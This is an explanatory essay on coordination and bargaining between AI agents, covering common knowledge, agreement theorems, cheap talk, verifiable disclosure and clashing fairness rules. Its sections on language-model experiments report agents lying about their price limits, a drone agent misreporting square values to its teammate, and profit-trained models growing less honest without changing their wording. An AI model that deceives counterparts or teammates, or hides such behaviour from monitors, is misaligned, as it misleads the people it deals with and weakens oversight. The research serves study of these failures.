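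Even when every message is sure to arrive, uncertainty about when it arrives can prevent common knowledge. Suppose each message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and neither agent can tell which. The sender must wait one second after sending to be sure that the message has arrived. The receiver must wait one second after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows this. The sender must therefore wait two seconds after sending to be sure that the receiver knows that the sender knows. Each further level takes another second, so the agents never reach common knowledge, which requires infinitely many levels.

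Agents that share a clock can gain common knowledge that a message arrived if delivery has a known time limit. For example, if a message states that it left at noon, and delivery takes at most one second, its arrival is common knowledge one second after noon. Halpern and Moses prove that, strictly speaking, no practical system achieves this, because clocks and delivery times are always somewhat uncertain. But few tasks need perfect simultaneity. Halpern and Moses also define a weaker state in which everyone learns a fact within a short interval of length ε. This is enough when actions may happen up to ε apart, as when a crane can wait a few minutes for a lorry.

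A shared record is a third option. Halpern and Moses show that if processors share a memory and base their knowledge on its contents, whatever all of them know is also common knowledge.

Agents that run inside one company's system and read one database come close to certainty. But when a database has copies at several sites, there is a short "window of vulnerability" in which only some copies include a new transaction. A public ledger such as a blockchain gives separate firms a similar record, with a similar lag. Programs that communicate over the ordinary internet can usually be highly confident that a message will arrive, because they can resend it if it is lost, but the network doesn't guarantee when it will arrive. Adding an expiry time to an offer doesn't solve this problem, because a buyer's program that accepts just before the offer expires can't tell whether its acceptance arrived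 in time.

Even a perfect record can establish only what a message said and that both sides have read it. Two programs can both know that an entry reads "delivery date: 12 March", and know that the other knows, while one takes it as the date of arrival and the other as the date of dispatch. The father's announcement also depended on the children having common knowledge that they all understood him. Halpern and Moses cite Clark and Marshall's account, in which people can gain common knowledge by being present together at an event or by belonging to the same community, as licensed drivers all know what a red light means. For computers, a shared record takes the place of being present together, and what their designers built in takes the place of a shared community. Designers at different firms may have built in different meanings.

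### Reaching the same beliefs by talking

Even with perfect delivery and clear terms, two programs may disagree about the facts, such as whether the press works. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a limit to such disagreement. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* explains the theorem using *Bayesian agents*, which start with a probability for every possible state of the world (their *prior*) and update it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. If two honest Bayesian agents have the same prior, and their current estimates of something are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal.

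Suppose the press works only if its motor and its rollers are both sound, and each part has an independent one-half chance of being sound. The seller's program has tested the motor and found it sound, and the buyer's program has done the same with the rollers. The seller's program announces a probability of 1/2 that the press works. It would have announced 0 if the motor were broken, so the buyer's program infers that the motor is sound and announces 1. The seller's program then infers that the rollers are sound and also moves to 1, so the two programs agree without having mentioned either part.

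People don't talk like Bayesians with a common prior. Aaronson imagines Bob putting the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice replying that she puts it at 90. If they were such Bayesians, Alice should expect her reply to move Bob's estimate to 90 per cent on average, rather than to 10 or 15.

Aaronson suspected that such conversations might take absurdly long, but proved otherwise. For two agents to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange on the order of

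1/(δε²)

messages. With both ε and δ at 0.1, this is about 1,000, multiplied by some constant. The bound doesn't depend on how much the agents know, and it still holds if each message is only two bits long. Doing the calculations is harder. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he calls impractical.

The theorem also holds approximately when agents are somewhat uncertain about who knows what. Neeman (1993) showed in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* that if two agents' estimates are only common *p*-belief, the estimates can differ by at most 1 − *p*. Monderer and Samet had earlier set the limit at 2(1 − *p*).

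Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose instead that the press works only if the motor and rollers are both metric or both imperial, and that each is independently equally likely to be either. Each program knows the type of one part. Whichever type it is, the program announces a 1/2 probability that the press works, so neither learns anything from the other. They agree immediately and permanently, although together they have enough information to settle the question. This is a version of an example in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), which proves that agreement does bring accuracy under a condition called rectangle substitutes. Roughly, the condition is that one agent's information is less useful the more of the other's is already known. The press example doesn't meet it, because the motor's type is useless until the rollers' type is known.

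Agents could instead announce which action they expect to be best. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) analyses a version of Aumann's procedure that works this way. The procedure can use arbitrarily many bits, even on problems that a well-designed exchange could solve with little communication.

### More tasks, more agents and different priors

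Aaronson's bound for two agents covers one question. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asked how long coordination takes between people and capable AI systems, and Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives the final results. There are *N* agents, which must agree to within ε on each of *M* tasks, and each task has up to *D* possible states. Nayebi proves that in some cases any method needs at least on the order of

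*M N*² log(1/ε)

bits. Twice as many tasks double this minimum, and twice as many agents quadruple it. Nayebi also gives a procedure that brings the agents to agreement, with a probability of failure of at most δ, after on the order of

*M N*² *D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The part with *D* can be enormous. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe the state of the press, *D* is about a million, and for two agents and one task *N*²*D* is about four million. These are worst-case figures, so a typical pair may need far less. On the other hand, Nayebi assumes that nobody misreports strategically, which a bargainer often has reason to do.

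The part with *D* is there because Nayebi drops the *common prior assumption*, which holds that agents would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. His agents first have to build a common prior through talk, and only then can they use Aaronson's method. For one broad class of procedures that work this way, he proves a minimum of

*M N*² (*Dν* + log(1/ε))

bits, where ν measures the distance between the agents' priors. If the priors are the same, ν is zero and *D* drops out.

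Aaronson points out that the common prior assumption requires agents to give the same probabilities to every possible reading of an ambiguous sentence, and to weigh evidence in the same way. Much of the criticism of Aumann's theorem therefore targets this assumption. In its defence, Aaronson gives an argument he credits to Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, such as different schools or friends. Before that influence they had the same prior, so the difference comes from experience. If we trace the differences back to conception, only genetic ones remain, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion they hold only because of their genes.

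The argument is weaker for AI systems from separate developers. Suppose one program learned from records in which 80 per cent of presses this old still work, and another from records in which 40 per cent do. If the programs agree on how reliable such records are, they can pool them as evidence. But their makers may also have chosen different network designs and training objectives, which affect how each program weighs any evidence, so the two may never have had the same prior.

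Agreement also requires each agent to know what kind of information the other has. The buyer's program could infer from the number 1/2 that the motor was sound only because it knew that the seller's program had tested the motor. Aaronson builds this knowledge into his description of the possible states, and Nayebi still assumes it even without a common prior. Two programs that have just connected over the internet may not share such a description.

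Language models trained on much the same human text probably have closer priors than two systems picked at random. But Nayebi's minimum multiplies the remaining distance between priors, ν, by the number of states, *D*. With a million states and a ν of only 0.01, *Dν* is still about 10,000.

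## Why does private information survive when agents can talk freely?

Nayebi's procedure for reaching agreement assumes honest reports, but both programs in the printing press sale have a reason to misstate their limits. Each can infer this about the other, so neither gives much weight to the other's claims, and faster communication would not make those claims more credible.

### How much a biased sender can say

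In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can carry when the sender's interests differ slightly from the receiver's. In a constructed example of their model, the buyer now owns the press, and the seller offers a maintenance plan. Only the seller's program knows how much maintenance the press needs. This amount, *t*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller's program sends a message, and the buyer's program then decides how much to buy. The buyer wants to buy exactly *t*. The seller wants to sell *t* + 0.1, but no more than that, because it hopes to keep the customer. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount bought and the amount it wanted. The extra 0.1 is the seller's *bias*.

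If the buyer's program took figures at face value, the seller's program would add 0.1 to all of them. If the buyer's program then subtracted 0.1, the seller's program would add 0.2. Exact figures therefore can't be believed, but a vaguer message can. Suppose the seller's program sends only "light" or "heavy", meaning below or above 0.3. The buyer's program buys the average for the range, which is 0.15 after "light" and 0.65 after "heavy". When the true need is exactly 0.3, the seller wants 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, so either word serves the seller equally well. Below 0.3 "light" gives the seller a better result, and above 0.3 "heavy" does, so its program gains nothing by lying.

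The line has to be at 0.3. If it were at 0.5, the buyer would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a seller whose press needed 0.45 would want 0.55. That is closer to 0.75, so it would say "heavy" and the messages would lose their meaning. For any bias *b*, the dividing line between two messages is

*x* = 1/2 − 2*b*

and an equilibrium with *N* different messages exists only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With *b* at 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the programs can use at most two distinct messages. The buyer receives "light" 30 per cent of the time and "heavy" 70 per cent, which conveys about 0.88 bits on average. A faster channel would not raise this limit. Ten distinct messages would require a bias below 1/180. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the dividing line reaches zero and the seller's program conveys nothing. Even with a small bias, there is another equilibrium in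 which the seller's program sends arbitrary messages and the buyer's program ignores them.

Both sides lose by this, on average about 0.031 for the buyer and 0.041 for the seller when there are two messages. If the seller's program had to tell the truth, the buyer would lose nothing and the seller only 0.01, so the seller would be better off without the freedom to lie. *Dynamic Information Design* (2020) distinguishes cheap talk from *information design* by the sender's commitment power. In cheap talk, the sender chooses its message after learning the facts, whereas in information design it binds itself to a rule about what it will reveal. A seller's program could do this only if the buyer could verify that the program followed the rule.

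### Why no procedure saves every sale

When two programs bargain over a price, both have secrets and their interests in it are directly opposed. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure, even one with sealed bids, a mediator or several rounds of offers, can guarantee an efficient result.

Their theorem is about a single item and two traders who each know only their own limit. The two limits vary independently over continuous ranges. These ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand whether a sale is worthwhile. Both traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain. Under these conditions, no procedure can have all four of the following properties:

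- the item changes hands whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's;
- neither side can gain by acting as if its limit were different;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider has to put in money.

The theorem also covers conversation, because a "procedure" can include any sequence of messages, offers and threats to leave. If the traders honestly reported their limits to a mediator who knew their strategies, the mediator could do for them whatever they would have done in a long negotiation. So if no mediator can achieve all four, no negotiation can either.

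To remove every reason to lie, a procedure has to make the price each side faces independent of what that side claims. For example, the buyer could pay the seller's stated limit, and the seller could receive the buyer's. If the seller's limit is 50 and the buyer's is 80, the buyer pays 50 and the seller receives 80. Neither side can gain by lying, but someone else has to supply the other 30.

The overlap between the ranges matters because if everyone knew that the seller's limit was between 40 and 60 and the buyer's between 60 and 80, a fixed price of 60 would always suit both, and neither would gain from lying about whether to trade.

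Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had a simple auction that shows the size of the loss. Each side secretly names a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Let the buyer's limit *v* and the seller's limit *c* each be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer that raises its bid slightly will win a few more sales, but it will also pay half the increase on every sale it would have made anyway. It therefore bids below its limit, unless that limit is so low that it has no chance of a sale. The seller asks for more than its limit for the same reason. One equilibrium is

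bid = (2/3)*v* + 1/12

ask = (2/3)*c* + 1/4

The bid reaches the ask only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, so the traders make a deal in 9/32 of cases, although a sale would be worthwhile in half. Their average gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile sale went through. They miss nearly half of the worthwhile sales but lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gain, because the missed sales are the least valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, when limits are spread evenly like this, no other procedure has a higher average gain.

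On a scale of 0 to 100, a buyer with a limit of 80 bids about 61.7 and a seller with a limit of 50 asks about 58.3, so the press sells for 60. If the buyer's limit is 70, it bids 55, which is below the seller's ask, and the press doesn't sell, even though a sale would have produced a gain of 20 for the two to share.

The theorem still applies if the programs can bid again after a failed attempt, because the second round is part of the procedure. Each program could work out the other's limit from the failed bids, but if they expected a second round, they would bid differently in the first to avoid revealing their limits.

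### War as a refused offer

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) discusses this theorem alongside James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states fight. Wars are costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that states can still fail to reach it because one of them cannot commit to keeping it, or because one has private information, such as its military strength, and a reason to misrepresent it.

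The second explanation works much like the auction. Suppose Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a disputed territory worth 1, and the two go to war if Country 2 refuses. War reduces each country's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so its expected payoff from war is 0.6 with a strong army and 0.2 with a weak one. It accepts any offer at least that good. Country 1 doesn't know which army it faces, but it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the army is strong.

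An offer of 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves Country 1 with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 leaves it with 0.8 if Country 2 is weak, but leads to war if Country 2 is strong, and Country 1 expects only 0.2 from a war. The low offer gives Country 1 an average of 0.62, so it makes that offer and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. The low offer is better as long as the chance of a strong army is below two thirds.

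If war comes, both countries do worse than they would have with any split giving Country 2 between 0.6 and 0.8. But Country 2 could not have prevented the war by saying it was strong, because a weak Country 2 would have said the same to get 0.6 instead of 0.2. A seller's program that holds out for 70 makes the same trade-off, since a higher demand brings in more if the buyer accepts but makes the buyer more likely to leave.

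### What happens when claims can be verified

In the discussion so far, nobody could check a claim. Software may be able to change this, because a program can let others inspect its records or code far more easily than a human negotiator can reveal his thoughts. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a classic result that makes verification look like a complete solution. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published it in 1981.

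Suppose presses have a quality score, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects. A seller can show a certified test report or stay silent, but it cannot forge a report. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay 50, so every seller with a score above 50 would show its report. The buyer would then infer that a silent seller has a score between 0 and 50, and pay 25, so every seller with a score above 25 would show its report. The same reasoning repeats until every seller with a score above 0 gains from disclosing. Sellers disclose without being required to, because the buyer would take silence as a sign of low quality. Economists call this *unravelling*.

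Unravelling can stop early if disclosure has a cost. If a certificate costs 10, sellers with scores below 20 stay silent, since a seller at 20 would net 10 with or without one. It also stops if the buyer isn't sure that the seller has a report. If half of all sellers have none, whatever their quality, silence is less suspicious, and sellers whose reports show scores below about 41 can stay silent and pass as sellers without one.

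Even when proof is free and available to everyone, a bargainer may not want to use it. The seller of a good press wants the buyer to know how good it is, but a buyer with a high limit doesn't want the seller to know that. Suppose the seller's limit is 50, the buyer's is either 60 or 80, and the seller makes a single final offer. A buyer who proves its limit will have to pay exactly that amount, so it gains nothing from the deal in either case. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses games of this kind, in which the informed side does not favour full disclosure because the other side would use the information to take everything above the minimum needed for a deal. It finds that in some equilibria the informed side can be worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

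Evidence can also reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton add a weak point to the example of the two countries. Country 2's weak point is in one of two places, and Country 1 can make a sneak attack on either, whether or not there is a war. Suppose Country 1 gains 0.05 and Country 2 loses 0.15 if the attack hits the right place, but Country 1 loses 0.1 if it hits the wrong one, so Country 1 won't attack on a guess. Inspectors could confirm that Country 2's army is strong, but they would also find the weak point.

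If a strong Country 2 admits the inspectors, it gets an offer of 0.6 and then loses 0.15 in the attack. If it keeps them out, it fights and expects 0.6. It therefore keeps them out and war follows, even though it could have proved its strength. Showing its strength without revealing the location might solve this, and DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss when such partial disclosure is enough. But sometimes the information that would settle a dispute is the same information an opponent could exploit, as with a buyer's limit.

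### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution makes disclosure depend on what the other side has bound itself to do with the information. Each player chooses a *device*, such as a computer program, that examines the other players' devices before acting. If the other devices have committed to a particular outcome, the device reveals its owner's information and plays its part. If another player's device has not, it withholds the information from that player and carries out a punishment.

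In the example, Country 2 could admit the inspectors on condition that Country 1 was bound not to attack the weak point, and to offer 0.65 if the army proved strong and 0.25 if it proved weak. In either case, Country 2 would get 0.05 more than it expects from war. Country 1 would average 0.63, more than the 0.62 it expects from its gamble, and there would be no war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices of this kind can support any achievable outcome in equilibrium, including any efficient one, as long as each player, knowing its own secret, expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. The proof avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem by dropping the requirement that no player could gain by acting as if its limit were different. The requirement is unnecessary here because a program that has to prove its limit cannot pretend to have another one. The two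 press programs could reveal their limits on condition that both had committed to the midpoint, and every worthwhile sale would go through. An earlier result by Françoise Forges allowed conditional commitments but not verified disclosure, so it still had to require that no player could gain by pretending.

There is a danger of going round in circles. If each program waits to see whether the other will disclose, neither ever does. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a program by Caspar Oesterheld that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. Their version sometimes discloses unconditionally as well, and the programs use a shared random signal so that they do this together. The chain of simulations then ends sooner or later. The price is that an opponent can exploit the program slightly, by at most

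*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. With ε at 0.01, this is about 2 per cent of *u*.

DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard that needs more transparency than present AI systems or human institutions have. A program would have to prove that the code it has shown controls its behaviour, and that code might reveal the secret. They suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other in full but report only what each side's device allows. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Agents from separate developers might still be unable to read each other's commitments, especially if these are encoded in the parameters of a neural network. The programs would also need to aim for the same deal, and the theorem supports many prices between 50 and 80 equally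 well.

### Language models with an information advantage

The theory describes agents that calculate perfectly, but language models do not. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested how five of them bargain when one side knows more. One copy of each model sold ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap, to another copy. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied whether both sides knew both price limits, only one side did, or neither did. They ran 80 trials per model in each of the four conditions.

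The models agreed in at least 97.5 per cent of trials in every condition. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the two limits came from ranges that never overlapped. The rice seller's limit was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so both could always accept a sale at $2.10.

| Model | Seller's share when only the seller knew both limits | Buyer's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
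|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

The side with more information got less than half of the gains every time. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had expected the reverse, based on economic models in which the informed side captures most of the gains. They attribute the result to the uninformed side opening with an extreme price and the informed side conceding towards it. Part of the mismatch may arise because some of those models let the informed side make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which nobody in this experiment could do. The researchers did try alternating offers in preliminary runs, however, and saw similar behaviour.

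They also had GPT-5.2 rate the honesty of each informed agent from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). A score of 2 meant that the agent withheld information without misleading anyone. The averages were between 1.01 and 1.26. In one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread it was selling. It told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold at that price.

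Cheap-talk theory predicts that a listener will discount such claims. The uninformed agents were instead slightly credulous, with averages between 2.25 and 2.69 on a similar scale where 2 meant critical evaluation. The informed side still got the smaller share, so on average its misleading claims did not secure the advantage theory predicts for the informed side. One model produced all these ratings and was also one of the five bargainers, so small differences between models mean little.

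Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. A supplier agent and a purchaser agent had ten rounds to agree on a price, and the supplier always spoke first. The purchaser would pay at most 120 for an item that cost the supplier 40 or, in a second set of runs, at most 150 for an item that cost 70, so there was always 80 to share. The researchers varied how much the supplier knew about the purchaser, from nothing, to a vague hint that the purchase was urgent, to confirmation that it was urgent and that there was no other supplier, to all of that plus the purchaser's exact budget.

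The supplier got its largest share when it knew the budget, 56 per cent in the first set and 68 per cent in the second. Theory predicts that knowing the budget helps the supplier, but a supplier that knew it could have held out for almost everything. The vague hint lowered the supplier's share in the first set and raised it in the second. When the supplier in the second set knew about the urgency and the lack of alternatives but not the budget, the two sides almost never agreed. Fearon's trade-off could explain this, since such a supplier has reason to demand more but doesn't know the most the purchaser will pay.

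That reading needs better evidence. Huang and colleagues ran each condition only three times, and they note that their records don't show which raw results belong to which condition. The conflict with the first study is also hard to interpret. In Huang and colleagues' study, the informed supplier always moved first and knew how desperate the purchaser was as well as its budget, while the agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study moved simultaneously. Either difference might explain why information helped in one study and not in the other, and neither study tests them separately.

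Huang and colleagues also tested an agent that had little reason to mislead anyone. Two simulated drones explored a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 2 points. The first drone could see the values and had to report them to the second. It was told to put the team's score ahead of its own. In eight runs, 72 of its 128 reports were false, and most of the false reports swapped 1s and 2s. In one round, it reported a square worth 2 as worth 0 and a square worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone took the square worth 1, and the first took the square worth 2. The team would have scored the same 3 points if the drones had swapped squares, so the false report only changed how the points were split. The experiment had no comparison in which the first drone had nothing to gain, so some of the false reports may have been errors.

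### Training for profit

Language models learn to negotiate mostly from human text, but developers can train them further on the results of negotiations. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, using reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. The reward was the trained agent's own share of the gains, or zero if there was no deal, and included no term for honesty.

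The first experiments trained only one side, using two different algorithms, and rewarding that side for profit was enough to make it less honest. A seller trained to face an uninformed buyer raised its prices by 35 or 47 per cent of the available gains, depending on the algorithm. Its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72, and its rate of closing deals fell by 13 or 28 percentage points. Buyers trained to face an uninformed seller pushed prices down by about 45 per cent of the gains, and their honesty scores fell by about 0.35.

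With one of the algorithms, the trained seller's average price was higher than the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. Bargaining theory rules this out by assuming that nobody accepts a deal worse than walking away. According to its instructions, the buyer could always buy at its limit elsewhere, but the rules didn't stop it from paying more.

The researchers then trained one model to play both roles against itself. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour, and fewer deals went through. With one algorithm, when only the buyer knew both limits, the two sides' total gains fell from 90.0 to 83.1 per cent of what was available. When the same model sold to an untrained buyer and neither knew the other's limit, the total fell by 14 percentage points. A price acceptable to both always existed, and both sides could have known that, so these losses are not the ones that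 Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable.

DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a similar earlier result from a 2017 study by Mike Lewis and colleagues, in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with people more often than a model that imitated human negotiators. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models might learn to haggle hard without losing so many deals.

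Training hardly changed the model's wording. In one trial over five kilograms of salt, the seller's limit was $4.52 and the buyer's was $6.17. As seller, the untrained model opened at $5.50 and spoke of a deal that worked for both sides. The trained model opened at $7.00, proposed a "mutually agreeable deal", and sold the salt for $6.50, 33 cents above the buyer's limit. Someone who monitored only the messages would have seen little difference between the two models.

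## Why do agents with the same facts disagree about a fair split?

Suppose both press programs have disclosed their limits, 50 for the seller and 80 for the buyer, and both know that another supplier would sell the buyer the same press for 70. The seller's program argues that the sale is worth 30 and each side should get half, so it asks for 65. The buyer's program argues that only gains over the disagreement point, meaning what each side would get without a deal, should count. The buyer could gain 10 by using the other supplier, which leaves 20 to share, so its program offers 60. Both arguments are reasonable, and no further fact would decide between them. If neither program gives way, the buyer pays the other supplier 70 and the seller keeps the press, even though both would have been better off at either 60 or 65.

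Agents with the same facts can disagree about a fair split because they follow different reasonable rules for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. They expect it to arise when companies train negotiating agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a rule. They compare it to the rival ideas of fairness that make international agreements on climate policy harder to reach.

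### Three rules and one game

A *welfare function* is a rule that ranks outcomes for a group. Write *v*₁ and *v*₂ for the two parties' payoffs and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for what they get at the disagreement point. Three common welfare functions are:

- the *utilitarian* function, *v*₁ + *v*₂, which favours the highest total;
- the *egalitarian* function, the smaller of *v*₁ − *d*₁ and *v*₂ − *d*₂, which favours the best result for the worst-off party;
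- the *Nash* function, (*v*₁ − *d*₁)(*v*₂ − *d*₂), which favours the highest product of the two gains.

Stastny and colleagues compare possible splits in a game about two people who want to go to a concert together. Each chooses Bach or Stravinsky without seeing the other's choice. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. They could also let a coin toss that both can see decide the concert, which gives the first player 3 and the second 1.5 on average.

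| Welfare function | Both choose Bach (4, 1) | Both choose Stravinsky (2, 2) | Shared coin toss (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (total) | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian (worst-off) | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash (product) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

The rules would still lead to different splits if the players used a weighted coin. If it lands on Bach with probability *p*, the players get 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p* on average. Their total, 4 + *p*, is highest when *p* is 1. The worse-off player's payoff, 2 − *p*, is highest when *p* is 0. The product of their payoffs, 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², is highest when *p* is one half.

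Much of the dispute comes down to whether one party's payoff can be measured against the other's. Suppose we record the second player's payoffs in units half the size, so that 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4. Nothing about the concerts has changed, but the outcomes are now (4, 2) and (2, 4). Both have a total of 6 and leave the worst-off player with 2, so the utilitarian and egalitarian rules no longer have a reason to prefer either composer. The Nash product doubles everywhere and still selects the fair coin. Someone who doubts that such comparisons make sense therefore has a reason to choose the Nash function. But the Nash function can leave a party worse off when the available outcomes improve, which the egalitarian function never does. Stastny and colleagues list five properties one might want from such a rule, and none of the four rules they compare has all five. (The fourth, named after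 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. Here it also selects the coin, which gives each player three quarters of its best result.)

Welfare functions can at least rule out some demands. Suppose the choice is between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), and the second player insists on (1, 11). An *impartial* rule does not depend on who gets which payoff, so it must rank (1, 11) equal to (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). Therefore, no impartial rule that satisfies Pareto-optimality could support the second player's demand.

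That kind of argument doesn't help the players choose between (4, 1) and (2, 2). If one company trains the first player to seek the highest total, and another trains the second player to protect whoever is worst off, the first always chooses Bach and the second always chooses Stravinsky. Both get nothing in every round, though each knows all the payoffs. They would also get nothing if the companies swapped rules, so greed isn't necessary for this failure. The first player would then choose Stravinsky and the second would choose Bach, each insisting on the concert that the other would enjoy more.

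### Why symmetric games are easier

A game is symmetric if, whenever the players could reach payoffs (*a*, *b*), they could also reach (*b*, *a*). In a symmetric version of the concert game, Bach yields (3, 2) and Stravinsky yields (2, 3). Choosing between them with a fair coin flip gives each player 2.5 on average. The total stays at 5, the worst-off player's average rises from 2 to 2.5, and the product of the players' average payoffs rises from 6 to 6.25, so the coin flip is acceptable under all three rules. Once the coin has landed, neither player gains by ignoring it, because a player who went to the other concert would be there alone.

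The original sale of the press, without a second supplier, was symmetric in the same way. Every division of the 30 had a mirror image, and 65 was the obvious midpoint. The second supplier broke that symmetry by giving the buyer a better alternative than the seller had.

Symmetry makes a fair solution available, but an agent may not be able to use it. Stastny and colleagues note that, unless modified, one of the two learning methods they tested would fail to coordinate even in the symmetric concert game.

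### Trained apart, tested together

The 2021 experiments used small learning agents, some little more than a table of probabilities and others small neural networks. The agents played four simple games and could not talk. Two of the games have one obvious way to cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour, so both do best by taking only coins of their own colour.

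The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems. The first is the repeated concert game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2). The second is a version of the Coin Game in which players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together. Always collecting these coins gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more than the other. An egalitarian rule would sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a different coin alone.

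The researchers trained agents with two methods, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) and approximate Markov tit-for-tat. An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour to earn more against its opponent's current behaviour. LOLA also accounts for how each adjustment will change what the opponent learns next, and it isn't given a welfare function. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat needs a welfare function. It learns a cooperative way to play that maximises this function, and a way to punish. During play, it compares the opponent's moves with the cooperative ones and punishes for a while if the opponent has gained too much by departing from them. The researchers trained some of these agents on the utilitarian function and the others on the total payoff minus a penalty for unequal payoffs, which is a milder rule than the egalitarian one.

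They then compared self-play with cross-play. They gave the top score to any result that was optimal under at least one of the rules in use, to avoid favouring one idea of fairness. In the two games with an obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same rule, and steeply when they followed different ones. LOLA agents had the same problem in the concert game, even though no one had given them a rule. Some pairs settled on Bach during training and others on Stravinsky, and agents from different pairs then failed to coordinate.

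A developer may not even know which rule an agent has learned. In the concert game, some of the tit-for-tat agents trained to maximize the total payoff instead learned to choose Stravinsky, the egalitarian outcome. Stastny and colleagues discarded those agents, which kept the comparison clean but excluded a kind of surprise that developers might face with real products.

Tit-for-tat handled the disagreement badly in two ways. In the concert game, it did not treat the other player's choice as defection, so it kept choosing its own concert and getting nothing. In the asymmetric Coin Game, it treated some moves that followed another impartial rule as defection and punished them. To the other agent, those moves were fair and the punishment was unprovoked.

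### Agents that can change their rule

Stastny and colleagues propose *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. By a *norm* they mean a way to behave, a test for whether someone has departed from it, and a punishment for doing so. Their modified tit-for-tat agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. It works as follows:

1. The agent picks a welfare function from its list, at random or in order of preference, and plays by it.
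2. If the other agent seems to be following a different welfare function, it picks again from its list.
3. If the other agent is defecting, it punishes as before.

An agent that checks whether its partner is using a different fairness rule before punishing it is less likely to mistake that difference for cheating. If two such agents accept the same two rules and each picks again at random after a mismatch, they have an even chance of matching each time, so the mismatch is unlikely to last long.

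In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common. The asymmetric Coin Game gave these scores, where 1 means a result that is optimal under some rule and 0 means complete failure:

| One agent accepts | Other accepts only the highest total | Other accepts only the inequality-averse rule | Other accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
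| Only the inequality-averse rule | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents' only rules clashed, the score could be as low as 0.12. It rose to 0.69 if one of them accepted both rules, and to 0.91 if the other did. But when the agents swapped rules, the clash did no harm and they scored 0.92, probably because the favoured player was then willing to let the other take extra coins and the other did not want them. In this game, unlike the concert game, two agents can each be more generous than the other requires without their choices conflicting.

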